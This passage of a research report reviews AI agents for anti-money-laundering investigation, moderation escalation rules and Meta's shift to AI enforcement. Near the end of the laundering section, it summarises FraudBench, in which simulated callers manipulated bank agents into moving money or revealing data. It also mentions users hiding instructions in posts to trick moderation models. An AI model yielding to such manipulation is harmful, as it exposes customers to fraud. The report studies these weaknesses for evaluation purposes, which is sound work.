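| Upbit | 2,303,765 | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% |

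The agent did worst on the biggest cases. In Bybit, Upbit and PlusToken, it saw less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers before it stopped. The 50-round limit doesn't fully explain this, because the agent stopped after 34 rounds on Upbit. The answer format may be part of the reason, since a language model can hardly write out a list of 431,719 transfers. The Bybit submission listed 2,085 transfers, nearly all correct, but someone reading only that list couldn't tell that 99% of the trail was missing.

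In ATO the agent submitted too many transfers, leaving out only one of those in the file. Its failure in BadgerDAO is harder to excuse because its searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only six, of which one was right.

Some of the apparent misses are disagreements over what belongs in the answer key. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent saw 193 relevant transfers that it did not submit, but 192 of them had a value of zero, and an investigator might well leave those out too. In the Vulcan Forged case, the agent left out some payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it couldn't confirm the payments' connection to the theft, which is a defensible reason.

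The agent's average F1 was 58.3%. Fu and colleagues don't make the comparison, but on their published counts, a program that submitted every transfer in every file without investigating would average about 58.0% and beat the agent in nine of the 24 cases. Its F1 would be this high because more than half the transfers are relevant in 14 of the 24 files. The program would still be a poor substitute for the agent, because its precision would average 47% against the agent's 81%. The agent's real achievement is its precision, but high precision is easier to achieve when so many transfers are relevant than it would be in a bank.

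Fu and colleagues also compared GPT-6 Astra with three other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna and Terra, running each three times on Bybit. All four had average precision of at least 87%. Sol encountered slightly more of the relevant transfers than Astra (2.2% against 2.0%), but its final lists included fewer than 5% of the relevant transfers it encountered, while Astra's included 52%. Astra's lists therefore held roughly ten times as many relevant transfers as Sol's. Astra also used nearly twice as many tokens, the word fragments that suppliers charge for.

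On three smaller cases, the models found nearly everything. About 98% of the transfers they missed had already appeared in their search results, so at that scale they lost the evidence while writing up their findings. A bank that pays for such an agent to search more might gain very little.

### Triage with evidence and altered facts

In AMLBench, the agent is told from the start that a crime took place. Most bank alerts, however, flag innocent activity, and triage has to separate these from the suspicious ones. In April 2026, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested a system for this step. The system follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it isn't quite an agent, but an agent could use the same components.

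The data are synthetic. The main set contains 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions sampled from a statistical model of confidential records at the bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues also used AMLSim, a simulator that inserts known laundering patterns among invented transactions. They built the collection of policy documents and past case notes themselves.

For each alert, the system retrieves a small bundle of evidence, such as the customer's profile, the relevant transactions, the bank's policy and similar past cases. A language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite an item from the bundle for each material claim. Software then checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match, and sends faulty answers back for correction.

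The system then runs counterfactual checks, which automatically change one detail of a case and run it again. For instance, if the model escalated an alert because of many deposits just below a reporting threshold, the system removes that pattern. A separate set of rules or a small scoring model determines whether the change should have mattered. The system also deletes an important piece of evidence to see whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasoning.

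Torres and colleagues compared the full system with fixed rules, two conventional machine-learning models and stripped-down versions of itself. Precision, recall and F1 in this table refer to the decision to escalate:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sentences the cited evidence supports | Correct response to deleted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – | – |
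| Model using summary features of each alert | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Model using the network of transactions | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With evidence retrieval | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

On its own, the language model did worse than both conventional models. Retrieval raised its F1 from 0.41 to 0.59, while the counterfactual checks added only 0.03. The checks had a larger effect on the explanations, raising the share of correct responses to deleted evidence from 57% to 76%. Errors in amounts and dates fell from 11% to 6% with retrieval, then to 3% with the checks. Invented policy fell from 14% to 5% with retrieval, then to 2% with the checks.

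The large gain from retrieval is easier to believe than the small one from the checks. Torres and colleagues don't give the number of test alerts or any margin of error, so the extra 0.03 could be due to chance. They don't name the language models, and they refer readers to a section on the counterfactual test procedure, but the paper has no such section. It's also unclear why testing an explanation should make the decision more accurate. By the reported figures, the best system still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, and nearly half of the alerts it did escalate were innocent.

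### Why an average is not enough

An agent with a good average can still treat identical cases differently. In two runs on AMLBench's SpankChain case, GPT-6 Astra submitted the same 30 relevant transfers, but it added five that were not in the answer key in one run and 23 in the other. At a bank, the run with 23 extra transfers might have put many more innocent payments under suspicion purely by chance.

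Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on a particular alert. If errors in separate runs are independent, meaning that a mistake in one run makes a mistake in the next no more or less likely, the chance of five right answers in five runs is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So if five customers had identical records, all five would get the right decision only 59% of the time.

Errors also build up within a single investigation. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

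0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

AMLAgent averaged about 122 tool calls per case. If it got each call right 99% of the time, it would complete a case of that length without a mistake only 29% of the time.

Real errors are often not independent. An agent might always be right on 90 out of 100 alerts and always wrong on the other ten. Its average accuracy is 90%, and it gives five right answers in five runs on 90% of the alerts. This makes it more consistent than an agent with the same average whose errors are independent, but running it again won't reveal its mistakes.

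If the agent's errors are independent, a bank can run the agent five times on each alert and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time. If the agent always makes the same mistakes, all five runs agree on the wrong answer and voting doesn't help. But repeated mistakes may have something in common. If the ten alerts all involve companies with hidden owners, the bank can send alerts about such companies to a reviewer.

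An early mistake can affect the rest of an investigation. If an agent opens the wrong customer's file at step two, the remaining 18 steps may be useless even if it carries them out correctly. For a given error rate per step, mistakes that cluster like this leave more than 82% of investigations free of mistakes, but make the others worse. An agent can also notice a mistake and recover, so it doesn't always need every step to succeed. The 82% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, though it is still a useful warning about long investigations.

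In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times to see where the runs diverged. When two runs differed, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps, which is not very surprising because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls. Differences in the choice or order of tools were associated with failure, while differences in details such as search wording were mostly harmless. Agents got 90% of runs right where the sequence of tools was most consistent, and 61% where it was least consistent. These rates are out of date because the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but a bank could apply the same method to a current agent.

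### How consistent newer agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks, and the cleaned version of τ-bench has 26 tasks in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Their measure of consistency ignores whether an agent is right and asks only whether it gets the same result each time. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its score for the task is

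(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues average the score over all tasks.

The researchers found that consistency was still modest across the models and two years of new releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still made many agents perform worse. The researchers set randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it, so the same models may vary more in ordinary use.

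Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 was right 79.5% of the time on the airline tasks and scored 0.829 for consistency. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, with independent errors, the expected consistency score over five runs would have been about 0.48, so its failures mostly fell on the same tasks. The exact figure deserves little weight because there were only 26 tasks. Results were worse on the more open-ended GAIA tasks, where Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 62.8%. A broader consistency score, which also covers the steps taken and the cost, fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Tracing money through unfamiliar accounts is probably more like the GAIA tasks than the airline ones.

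Disagreement between an agent's runs can be a sign of error. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models. On tasks where a model took at most two different routes, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% where it took four or more. Part of the gap exists because hard tasks produce both more routes and more errors. On easy tasks alone, the gap shrank to about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing runs also can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time.

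How consistent an agent needs to be depends on how its answer is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that people may be able to put up with unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from software that works on its own. By that standard, an agent that only recommends a decision, such as FIS's, can be less consistent, provided the analyst actually checks its work.

### What these tests can't show

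Suspicious transactions make up a much smaller share of real bank data than relevant transfers do of most AMLBench files. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) puts confirmed suspicious cases at less than 1% of transactions. An agent that catches 80% of bad transfers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would have a precision of 94% if half of all transfers were bad, but only 14% if 1% were. A bank therefore can't assume that an agent's precision on a benchmark will hold for its own alerts.

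Banks also work with incomplete records. On a blockchain an agent can follow money from address to address, but a bank usually can't follow it once it reaches another bank. AMLBench rewards an agent for finding transfers in the file, but doesn't test whether the agent notices that it needs a record it can't get. Torres and colleagues describe a test with incomplete and conflicting evidence, but don't report its results. The records in AMLBench also stay fixed during the investigation, while Fu and colleagues point out that real criminals may still be moving the money.

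These tests can't harm customers. AMLAgent's score fell when it submitted 282 irrelevant transfers in the ATO case, but in a bank the same mistake might have left some people unable to pay their rent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic, a difference that an average success rate doesn't show. It also warns that the ranking of agents can change with the tasks, their difficulty and the judge used for scoring, so a bank shouldn't pick a supplier because of a small lead in one benchmark.

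Finally, criminals adapt to the agent. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested this with customer-service agents at a fictional bank. A language model played a caller who tried to talk the agent into something unsafe, such as moving money or giving out private details. In the harder scenarios, the caller failed or revealed something suspicious, then made a request that would have been fine from anyone else. For example, the agent might have to remember a customer's admission that the money in an account is someone else's payroll when the customer then asks for an ordinary transfer between their own accounts.

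The four agents handled between 49% and 65% of the 107 attempts safely. They did worst with money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. No agent stopped more than two of those nine attempts. The best agent, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 64.5% when the researchers supplied the relevant bank policies and 51% when it had to find them itself.

These results are preliminary and come from one attempt per scenario. Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, whose software carried the test traffic. Another language model graded the conversations, with no separate check of what the agent had done to the accounts. The test included no honest customers, so it can't show how many of them a more suspicious agent would turn away. The simulated caller changed tactics during a call, but nobody rewrote the attacks after seeing which ones worked, which a gang that phones the same bank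 every day would do.

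## When a moderation model should pass a case to a person

Since reviewers can't check every decision a moderation model makes, it makes sense to send them the ones most likely to be wrong. To do so, the platform has to estimate the chance of a mistake for each post before anyone knows the right answer. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to make this estimate. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers.

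### The signals and the second model

The first model receives a post and a definition, such as one for hate speech. It must say whether the post fits the definition by answering with a single number: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the definition doesn't settle the case. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it writes one, so the platform can see how close the decision was. If 1 has a probability of 90% and 0 has 10%, the gap is 80 points. At 55% and 45%, the answer is still 1, but it deserves less trust because the gap is only 10 points.

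Bachar and colleagues used this gap, the highest single probability, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and 1 when two answers share it equally. The 90–10 split gives 0.47 and the 55–45 split gives 0.99.

The model's output also includes a confidence score from 0 to 100, and an answer of 2 or 3 is itself a warning. The platform can send cases answered 2 to a senior reviewer and use those answered 3 to find rules that need rewriting. The researchers also tried having the model write out its reasoning first, but this inflated its confidence scores and made them a worse guide to accuracy, so they left those results out. This is a problem for using the method on agents, which usually write out their reasoning before they act.

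The second model is a ridge regression, which multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts z, which is 1 if the first model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training looks for the weights that minimise

average of (z − prediction)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The λ term keeps the weights small. Without it, the regression could give large, opposite weights to signals that measure nearly the same thing, such as entropy and the gap. A final step turns the regression's output into a probability that the first model is right.

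### How many mistakes it found

The text test used 1,680 English passages labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The video test used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for violent death and conflict, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. Bachar and colleagues tried nine first models on the videos and seven of them on the text. All nine are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For comparison, the researchers also escalated cases using each probability signal alone.

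The final comparison covered about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong, and about 300 video decisions, 45 of them wrong. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for recognising right decisions and the F1 for recognising wrong ones. The F1 for right decisions is a poor guide alone, because trusting every video decision would score about 92% on it.

| Test and first model | Macro-F1, best single signal | Macro-F1, second model | Escalated, cheapest single signal | Escalated, second model |
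|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, GPT-4o mini | 65% | 82% | 331 | 148 |
| Text, GPT-4.1 mini | 75% | 80% | 258 | 212 |
| Video, GPT-4o mini | 71% | 74% | 107 | 80 |
| Video, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 53% | 61% | 162 | 64 |
| Video, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65% | 58% | 90 | 20 |

On text, the second model was better than any single signal at ranking right decisions above wrong ones for all seven first models. On video, this was true for only three of the nine. Judging such a system by how much reviewing it saves can be misleading. In the last row, there were only 20 escalations, so reviewers could see at most 20 of the 45 mistakes, and more than half went through.

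### The handover rule

Whether a case is worth reviewing depends on more than the chance of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong, C the cost of the mistake, r the cost of a review, and q the chance that the reviewer corrects a mistake. If the platform lets the decision stand, the expected cost is p × C. If it escalates, it pays r, and some mistakes still get through, so the expected cost is r + p × (1 − q) × C. Escalation is cheaper when

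p × q × C > r

With C = $200, r = $4 and q = 0.8, the break-even point is 4 / (0.8 × 200), or 2.5%. The platform should escalate even when the model is 97% likely to be right, because the 3% chance of error is above the break-even point.

The threshold falls quickly as mistakes become more serious. These costs are invented, with r and q as before:

| Mistake | C | Escalate when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
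| Hiding a harmless comment | $20 | 25% |
| Locking an honest user out for a week | $200 | 2.5% |
| Banning an honest seller who loses a livelihood | $50,000 | 0.01% |

At a threshold of one in 10,000, the rule effectively requires a review of every ban. To show that a group of decisions has an error rate that low, the platform would need about 30,000 checked decisions with no mistakes. A careful review of a ban would cost more than $4, but even at $40 the threshold would be only 0.1%.

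The result also depends on whose losses count. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a company loses when customers leave. By that measure, banning a seller may cost a large platform almost nothing, so following the formula would mean letting the ban stand. For the rule to protect the person affected, C has to include the harm to them.

The formula assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn 1% of correct decisions, and each of these errors also costs $200, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 3.7%. Missed mistakes raise it too. If reviewers catch only 20% of mistakes (q = 0.2), as might happen when they approve nearly everything a machine proposes, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 10%. Improving the reviewing is usually better than escalating fewer cases, although sending fewer cases to bad reviewers does save money. One easy improvement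 is to show reviewers the original post, since Kath and colleagues cite work in which language models often left the offensive words out of their explanations.

The rule also changes how to read the savings in the Zefr study. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, so with a perfect reviewer, escalation would pay only when p exceeded 64%. But their cost formula adds the cost of each missed mistake and also subtracts the cost of each one caught. This counts each catch twice and halves the break-even point to 32%.

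For GPT-4o mini on text, the reported cost fell from $132 with the best single signal to $38 with the second model. A back-calculation from the published scores suggests that the second model caught roughly 100 of the 150 mistakes by escalating 148 cases. If a mistake costs one unit and every cost counts once, the 50 missed mistakes and 148 reviews cost about 145 units, compared with 150 for no review at all. The single signal caught a similar number of mistakes but needed 331 reviews, which brought its total to around 250 units. The second model therefore chose cases much better, but at these costs reviewing them barely reduced the total.

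At $4 per review and $200 per mistake, passing on every case with at least a 2.5% chance of error would send nearly everything to reviewers, because the first model was wrong on one text decision in six. Bachar and colleagues considered only thresholds between a 30% and a 65% chance of error, so their results provide little evidence of how well the method works for serious penalties.

### When the probability is wrong

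The handover rule requires p to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 5% of the decisions given a 5% chance of error are wrong. Suppose the second model puts p at 1% for a group of decisions and the true rate is 5%. The platform lets them stand, although a $4 review would have prevented an expected loss of $8 on each. Over 100,000 such decisions, its expected loss is $400,000 more than if it had reviewed them. If the estimate is 5% and the true rate is 1%, the platform pays $4 per review to prevent an expected loss of $1.60.

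A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Dividing every p by ten would keep the riskiest cases first, but the platform would escalate far too few of them. Bachar and colleagues adjusted their scores to behave like probabilities. They report measures of ranking, classification and cost, but no direct test of calibration.

They also rebalanced the training data. The first models were right on 80% to 90% of the videos, so the researchers discarded many correct decisions to make mistakes a larger share of the data. This common technique can make mistakes look more frequent than they are in real use. Suppose 15% of decisions in the training data are wrong, but only 2% on the live platform. If nothing else differs, a decision with a score of 10% has only about a 1.3% chance of being wrong. Under the $200 rule, the platform would escalate that case when it should let the decision stand.

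A platform can correct this by checking a sample of live decisions, including ones it did not escalate. It should check each language separately, because calibration can be good on average but bad for a particular language.

### Mistakes that confidence doesn't reveal

Token probabilities show how likely a model is to give an answer, and a model can be very likely to give a wrong one. The second model seems to have missed about a third of GPT-4o mini's mistakes on text. Agents are probably harder to check this way, because an early mistake in an investigation may not lower the agent's confidence in its final answer.

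A disputed rule causes a different problem, because there may be no agreed mistake to predict. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the written policy of the social network Bluesky and asked them to label real posts. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, mostly agreed, but where they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. On borderline rudeness, for instance, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", while Qwen cited the exceptions.

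Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 means people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. A model's confidence in its reading of such a rule doesn't settle whether the reading is right. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide that, and then apply the decision to similar posts.

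Models can also make confident mistakes on unfamiliar dialects. A slur that outsiders use as an insult may be a friendly word within the group it targets. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how models treat these reclaimed slurs and whether they apply their own policies consistently across communities. If the people who labelled the training data didn't know the friendly use, the second model will learn that flagging the word is correct, and it will report a low p for posts where p should be high.

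New events have a similar effect. After a terrorist attack, an ordinary place name might become a taunt within hours, and neither model has seen it used that way. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy. Software estimates how closely each new item resembles those that experts have already labelled, and gives the experts the least familiar ones first. Pinterest does this to build better test sets, but a platform could escalate unfamiliar posts in the same way, however confident the model was. This method wouldn't help with the place name if the software considered only the words, because the post would look familiar.

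### Whether a model can moderate from written rules

Changing a written policy is quick if a model can read the new version. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) calls giving a model the written rules "policy-as-prompt" and argues that this cannot govern a community by itself. The paper is a short argument without an experiment, and it makes two different kinds of objection.

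Some of the objections concern reliability. A platform's policy is only one of several sets of instructions a model receives, and the model's developer can give its own instructions priority. A user may also hide instructions in a post to trick the model. The other objections concern who makes the rules and who answers for them. A community works out what its rules mean when its moderators discuss hard cases. If a model handles those cases, volunteers lose expertise, and the community may start rewriting its rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues add that models learn from "a warped mirror of past language" and cannot take responsibility for a decision, so they should only assist people.

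The best evidence against the reliability objections comes from Pinterest. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, compared models with a single review by a trained professional who was not a policy expert. Experts supplied the correct labels. The table gives the difference from that single review, in percentage points, for two undisclosed policy areas:

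| Who labelled the content | F1, area A | F1, area B | False-positive rate, area A | False-positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, majority vote | +3.4 | +2.7 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 | +3.3 | +3.7 |
| Three language models, majority vote | −1.8 | −0.6 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −4.5 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 | −2.7 | +2.1 |

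Gemini matched or beat the single reviewer on F1, though it wrongly flagged more content. The vote of three models came close. Three reviewers voting together had a higher F1 than any model, so matching one trained reviewer is not a very high standard. Tian and colleagues likewise found that models performed about as well as one non-expert but worse than experts.

These results may not justify automatic enforcement. Pinterest's researchers tested their own company's system, and in area A they had tuned the instructions to reduce false positives. Pinterest uses the labels only to estimate how much harmful content people see, so a wrong label doesn't remove anyone's post. Where violations are as rare as fraud in the earlier payments example, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

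*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency more directly by comparing seven models' judgments of whether posts were rude with those of Bluesky's moderation service and two of the researchers. The models, which included GPT-5, agreed with Bluesky's decisions 84% to 91% of the time, while the human judgments agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time. The test was simpler than ordinary moderation because it used a one-sentence definition of rudeness and English text posts without replies, links or pictures.

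The test also included a small example of the problem with competing instructions. Some suppliers' content filters blocked posts before the model could label them. Chou and colleagues counted each blocked post as a violation, so the supplier's filter determined those results instead of Bluesky's definition.

Majumdar and colleagues used the fuller policy and posts with pictures. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 achieved an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's system flagged no innocent posts but caught only 12% of the violations. Gemini caught 67%, but nearly half of the posts it flagged were innocent. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so these figures depend on a few dozen posts, and the researchers who labelled them were not professional moderators. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But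 Bluesky's policy is short, at about 3,000 words. Meta, which already uses AI to enforce its rules, has a policy of about 26,000 words.

On this evidence, a good current model can apply a clear written rule about as well as one trained moderator, at least to a self-contained post. That weakens the claim that written instructions are too unreliable to use, although none of these tests included posts designed to trick the model. The evidence doesn't resolve the objection about who makes the rules and is accountable for them, since a perfectly consistent model could still apply a bad interpretation to everyone.

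A model's consistency can make appeals less useful. A second human moderator may notice that the first misread a rule, but the same model, given the same instructions and evidence, will probably repeat its mistake. An appeal against a serious penalty should therefore go to a person who can question how the model interpreted both the rule and the post.

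## Meta's use of AI to enforce its rules and ban accounts

During 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, moved much of its rule enforcement from human reviewers to language models. Over the same period, many users complained that Meta had banned them for things they hadn't done. The language models may be wrongly banning some users, but the complaints began well before the change, and Meta says that older software was behind several of the best-documented cases. Meta also says that the new systems make fewer mistakes than people do, but it has published too little for anyone outside the company to check.

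### From contractors to language models

Meta began using AI to find extremist and violent posts in 2017, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). It also paid outside companies such as Accenture for human reviewers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). WYSU (2025) reported that by May 2025 Meta was claiming that language models had begun to outperform people in "select policy areas".

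On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would do so only once the new systems consistently outperformed its current methods. People would still write the rules, evaluate the AI and make the most complex and serious decisions. Meta employs thousands of contractors to review content, and it didn't say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

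The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The report relied on four people familiar with the plans, according to iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which relays it. The 50% is a share of the work that would otherwise have gone to people, so it excludes decisions that older software was already making.

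Accounts of the Financial Times report disagree on when this happened. iFeng says that Meta replaced the requests this year, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the change in 2025. Half the work moved within about six months if iFeng is right, or before Meta announced the plan if The Decoder is right. Either timeline is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in March that it was "experimenting" with these systems.

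heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds some details from the same report. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini at first and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The training data included earlier decisions by human reviewers on appeals. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast, said that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and complained that Meta lacked good measures of performance. Meta rejects this criticism. It also denies that saving money is the main purpose, though the Financial Times's sources expect savings of billions of dollars a year.

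Meta was cutting its own staff too. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) reports that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. In May the company laid off 10% of its employees and called off planning for a second round in November. Those figures cover the whole company, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the people who left included some who had judged accounts and handled appeals.

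By late November 2026, employees were telling the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran moderation. Accounts of the interviews differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs removed half or two-thirds of some teams. The employees said that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users now had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta defended the new systems, repeated its test results and pointed out that users can appeal.

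It isn't clear how much of this work agents do. Most of what Meta describes sounds like labelling. In one example that goes beyond labelling, a system spotted a stolen account by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A reviewer who saw only one of these signs would probably have thought it harmless.

### What Meta's figures measure

| Meta's figure | Period or date | What it describes |
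|---|---|---|
| Over two times more violating adult sexual solicitation caught, with over 60% fewer mistakes | March 2026 | Early tests, compared with review teams |
| 5,000 scam attempts a day stopped | March 2026 | Attempts that no existing review team had caught |
| Over 80% fewer user reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities | March 2026 | Early tests |
| 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found | June to November 2026 | Average in tests, compared with people |
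| More than 90% of removals correct on Facebook, more than 87% on Instagram | Third quarter of 2025 | Posts and other content, before the March plan |

The most striking result is for adult solicitation, where Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that the systems caught "over two times more" violating content than people did and cut the error rate by over 60%. The first figure is ambiguous, because "two times more" can mean twice as much or three times as much.

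Suppose people remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly and 100 by mistake, and the AI lowers the share of wrong removals from 10% to 4%. If it catches twice as many real violations, it correctly removes 1,800 posts and wrongly removes 75. If it catches three times as many, it correctly removes 2,700 and wrongly removes about 113, so more innocent users lose a post than before, even though a smaller share of removals are wrong.

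The later figures are less impressive but cover both kinds of error. Meta says that on average its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more real violations. If people got 10% of removals wrong, the AI would get 8.7% wrong, which would be a small improvement.

In its announcements, Meta doesn't give the size of the test sample, explain how it chose the posts, or define a mistake. Meta says that before deployment it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a mistake might mean a disagreement with them. It might also mean a removal that Meta later reversed on appeal. Under that definition, making appeals harder to win would make the mistake rate look better.

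It's also unclear which model the figures apply to. The Financial Times reported the 13% and 10% figures in June, and in November Meta was still presenting them as results from its "latest tests". If Meta switched from Gemini to Muse Spark between those dates, the figures may apply to only one of the models.

Average accuracy could also improve while accuracy falls for some users. As an invented example, suppose 80% of decisions are in English and people get 10% wrong in every language. If the AI gets 7% wrong in English and 15.5% wrong in other languages, the average is 8.7%, which is exactly 13% fewer mistakes, but users of other languages would face 55% more. Employees do complain about performance in languages other than English. Meta says that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but it gives no accuracy for any of them.

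Testing them all would take a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 8.7% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs to check nearly 8,000 removals by the AI and as many by people. Meta can easily find that many in English, but it might not have enough bans to check in a language with few speakers. Meta hasn't published separate results for bans.

Nobody outside Meta appears to have checked these results. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the four chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), welcomes the possible benefits of the March plan but asks Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. It also calls for regular audits of real decisions. Meta set up the board to review its moderation decisions.

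Meta's older figures at least include an error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) measures "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, and concludes that about one removal in ten was a mistake. It also puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted. This second figure is much lower mostly because it counts all posts, and the great majority are innocent and were never removed. Users posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter. If they posted 200 billion, a rate below 0.1% could still mean up to 200 million wrong removals.

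The mistake rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". Meta didn't say how long that period lasted or how many posts were involved.

Meta has also begun using AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If it uses similar models to enforce the rules and to check what enforcement missed, both may miss the same posts. Measurements based on human labels aren't perfectly stable either. The estimated share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

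### Why banning an account is different from removing a post

A banned user can lose photographs, friends, customers and the usual way of reaching Meta all at once, while a user who loses only a post can normally still use the account to appeal, answer messages and tell followers what happened. In comments to the Oversight Board, some banned users said they had opened a new account just to buy a subscription that includes live support. Some of them said they lost that account too, because Meta forbids banned users from opening new ones.

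The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes the two ways Meta bans accounts. Most violations go through a strikes system, in which Meta removes the post and may add a strike that expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and Meta disables the account when strikes reach a set threshold. Meta can also disable an account after a single post if it considers the violation egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

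The strikes system protects honest users from occasional errors. Suppose a user posts 500 times a year and software wrongly removes one innocent post in 1,000. The chance that she loses at least one post is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Her chance of a wrongful ban is only about one in 6,000 if a ban takes five strikes and the errors are independent, but it is 39% if one removal is enough. Few violations carry an immediate ban, so the real risk is much lower than 39%, but for those violations a single wrong decision about one post can get an account banned.

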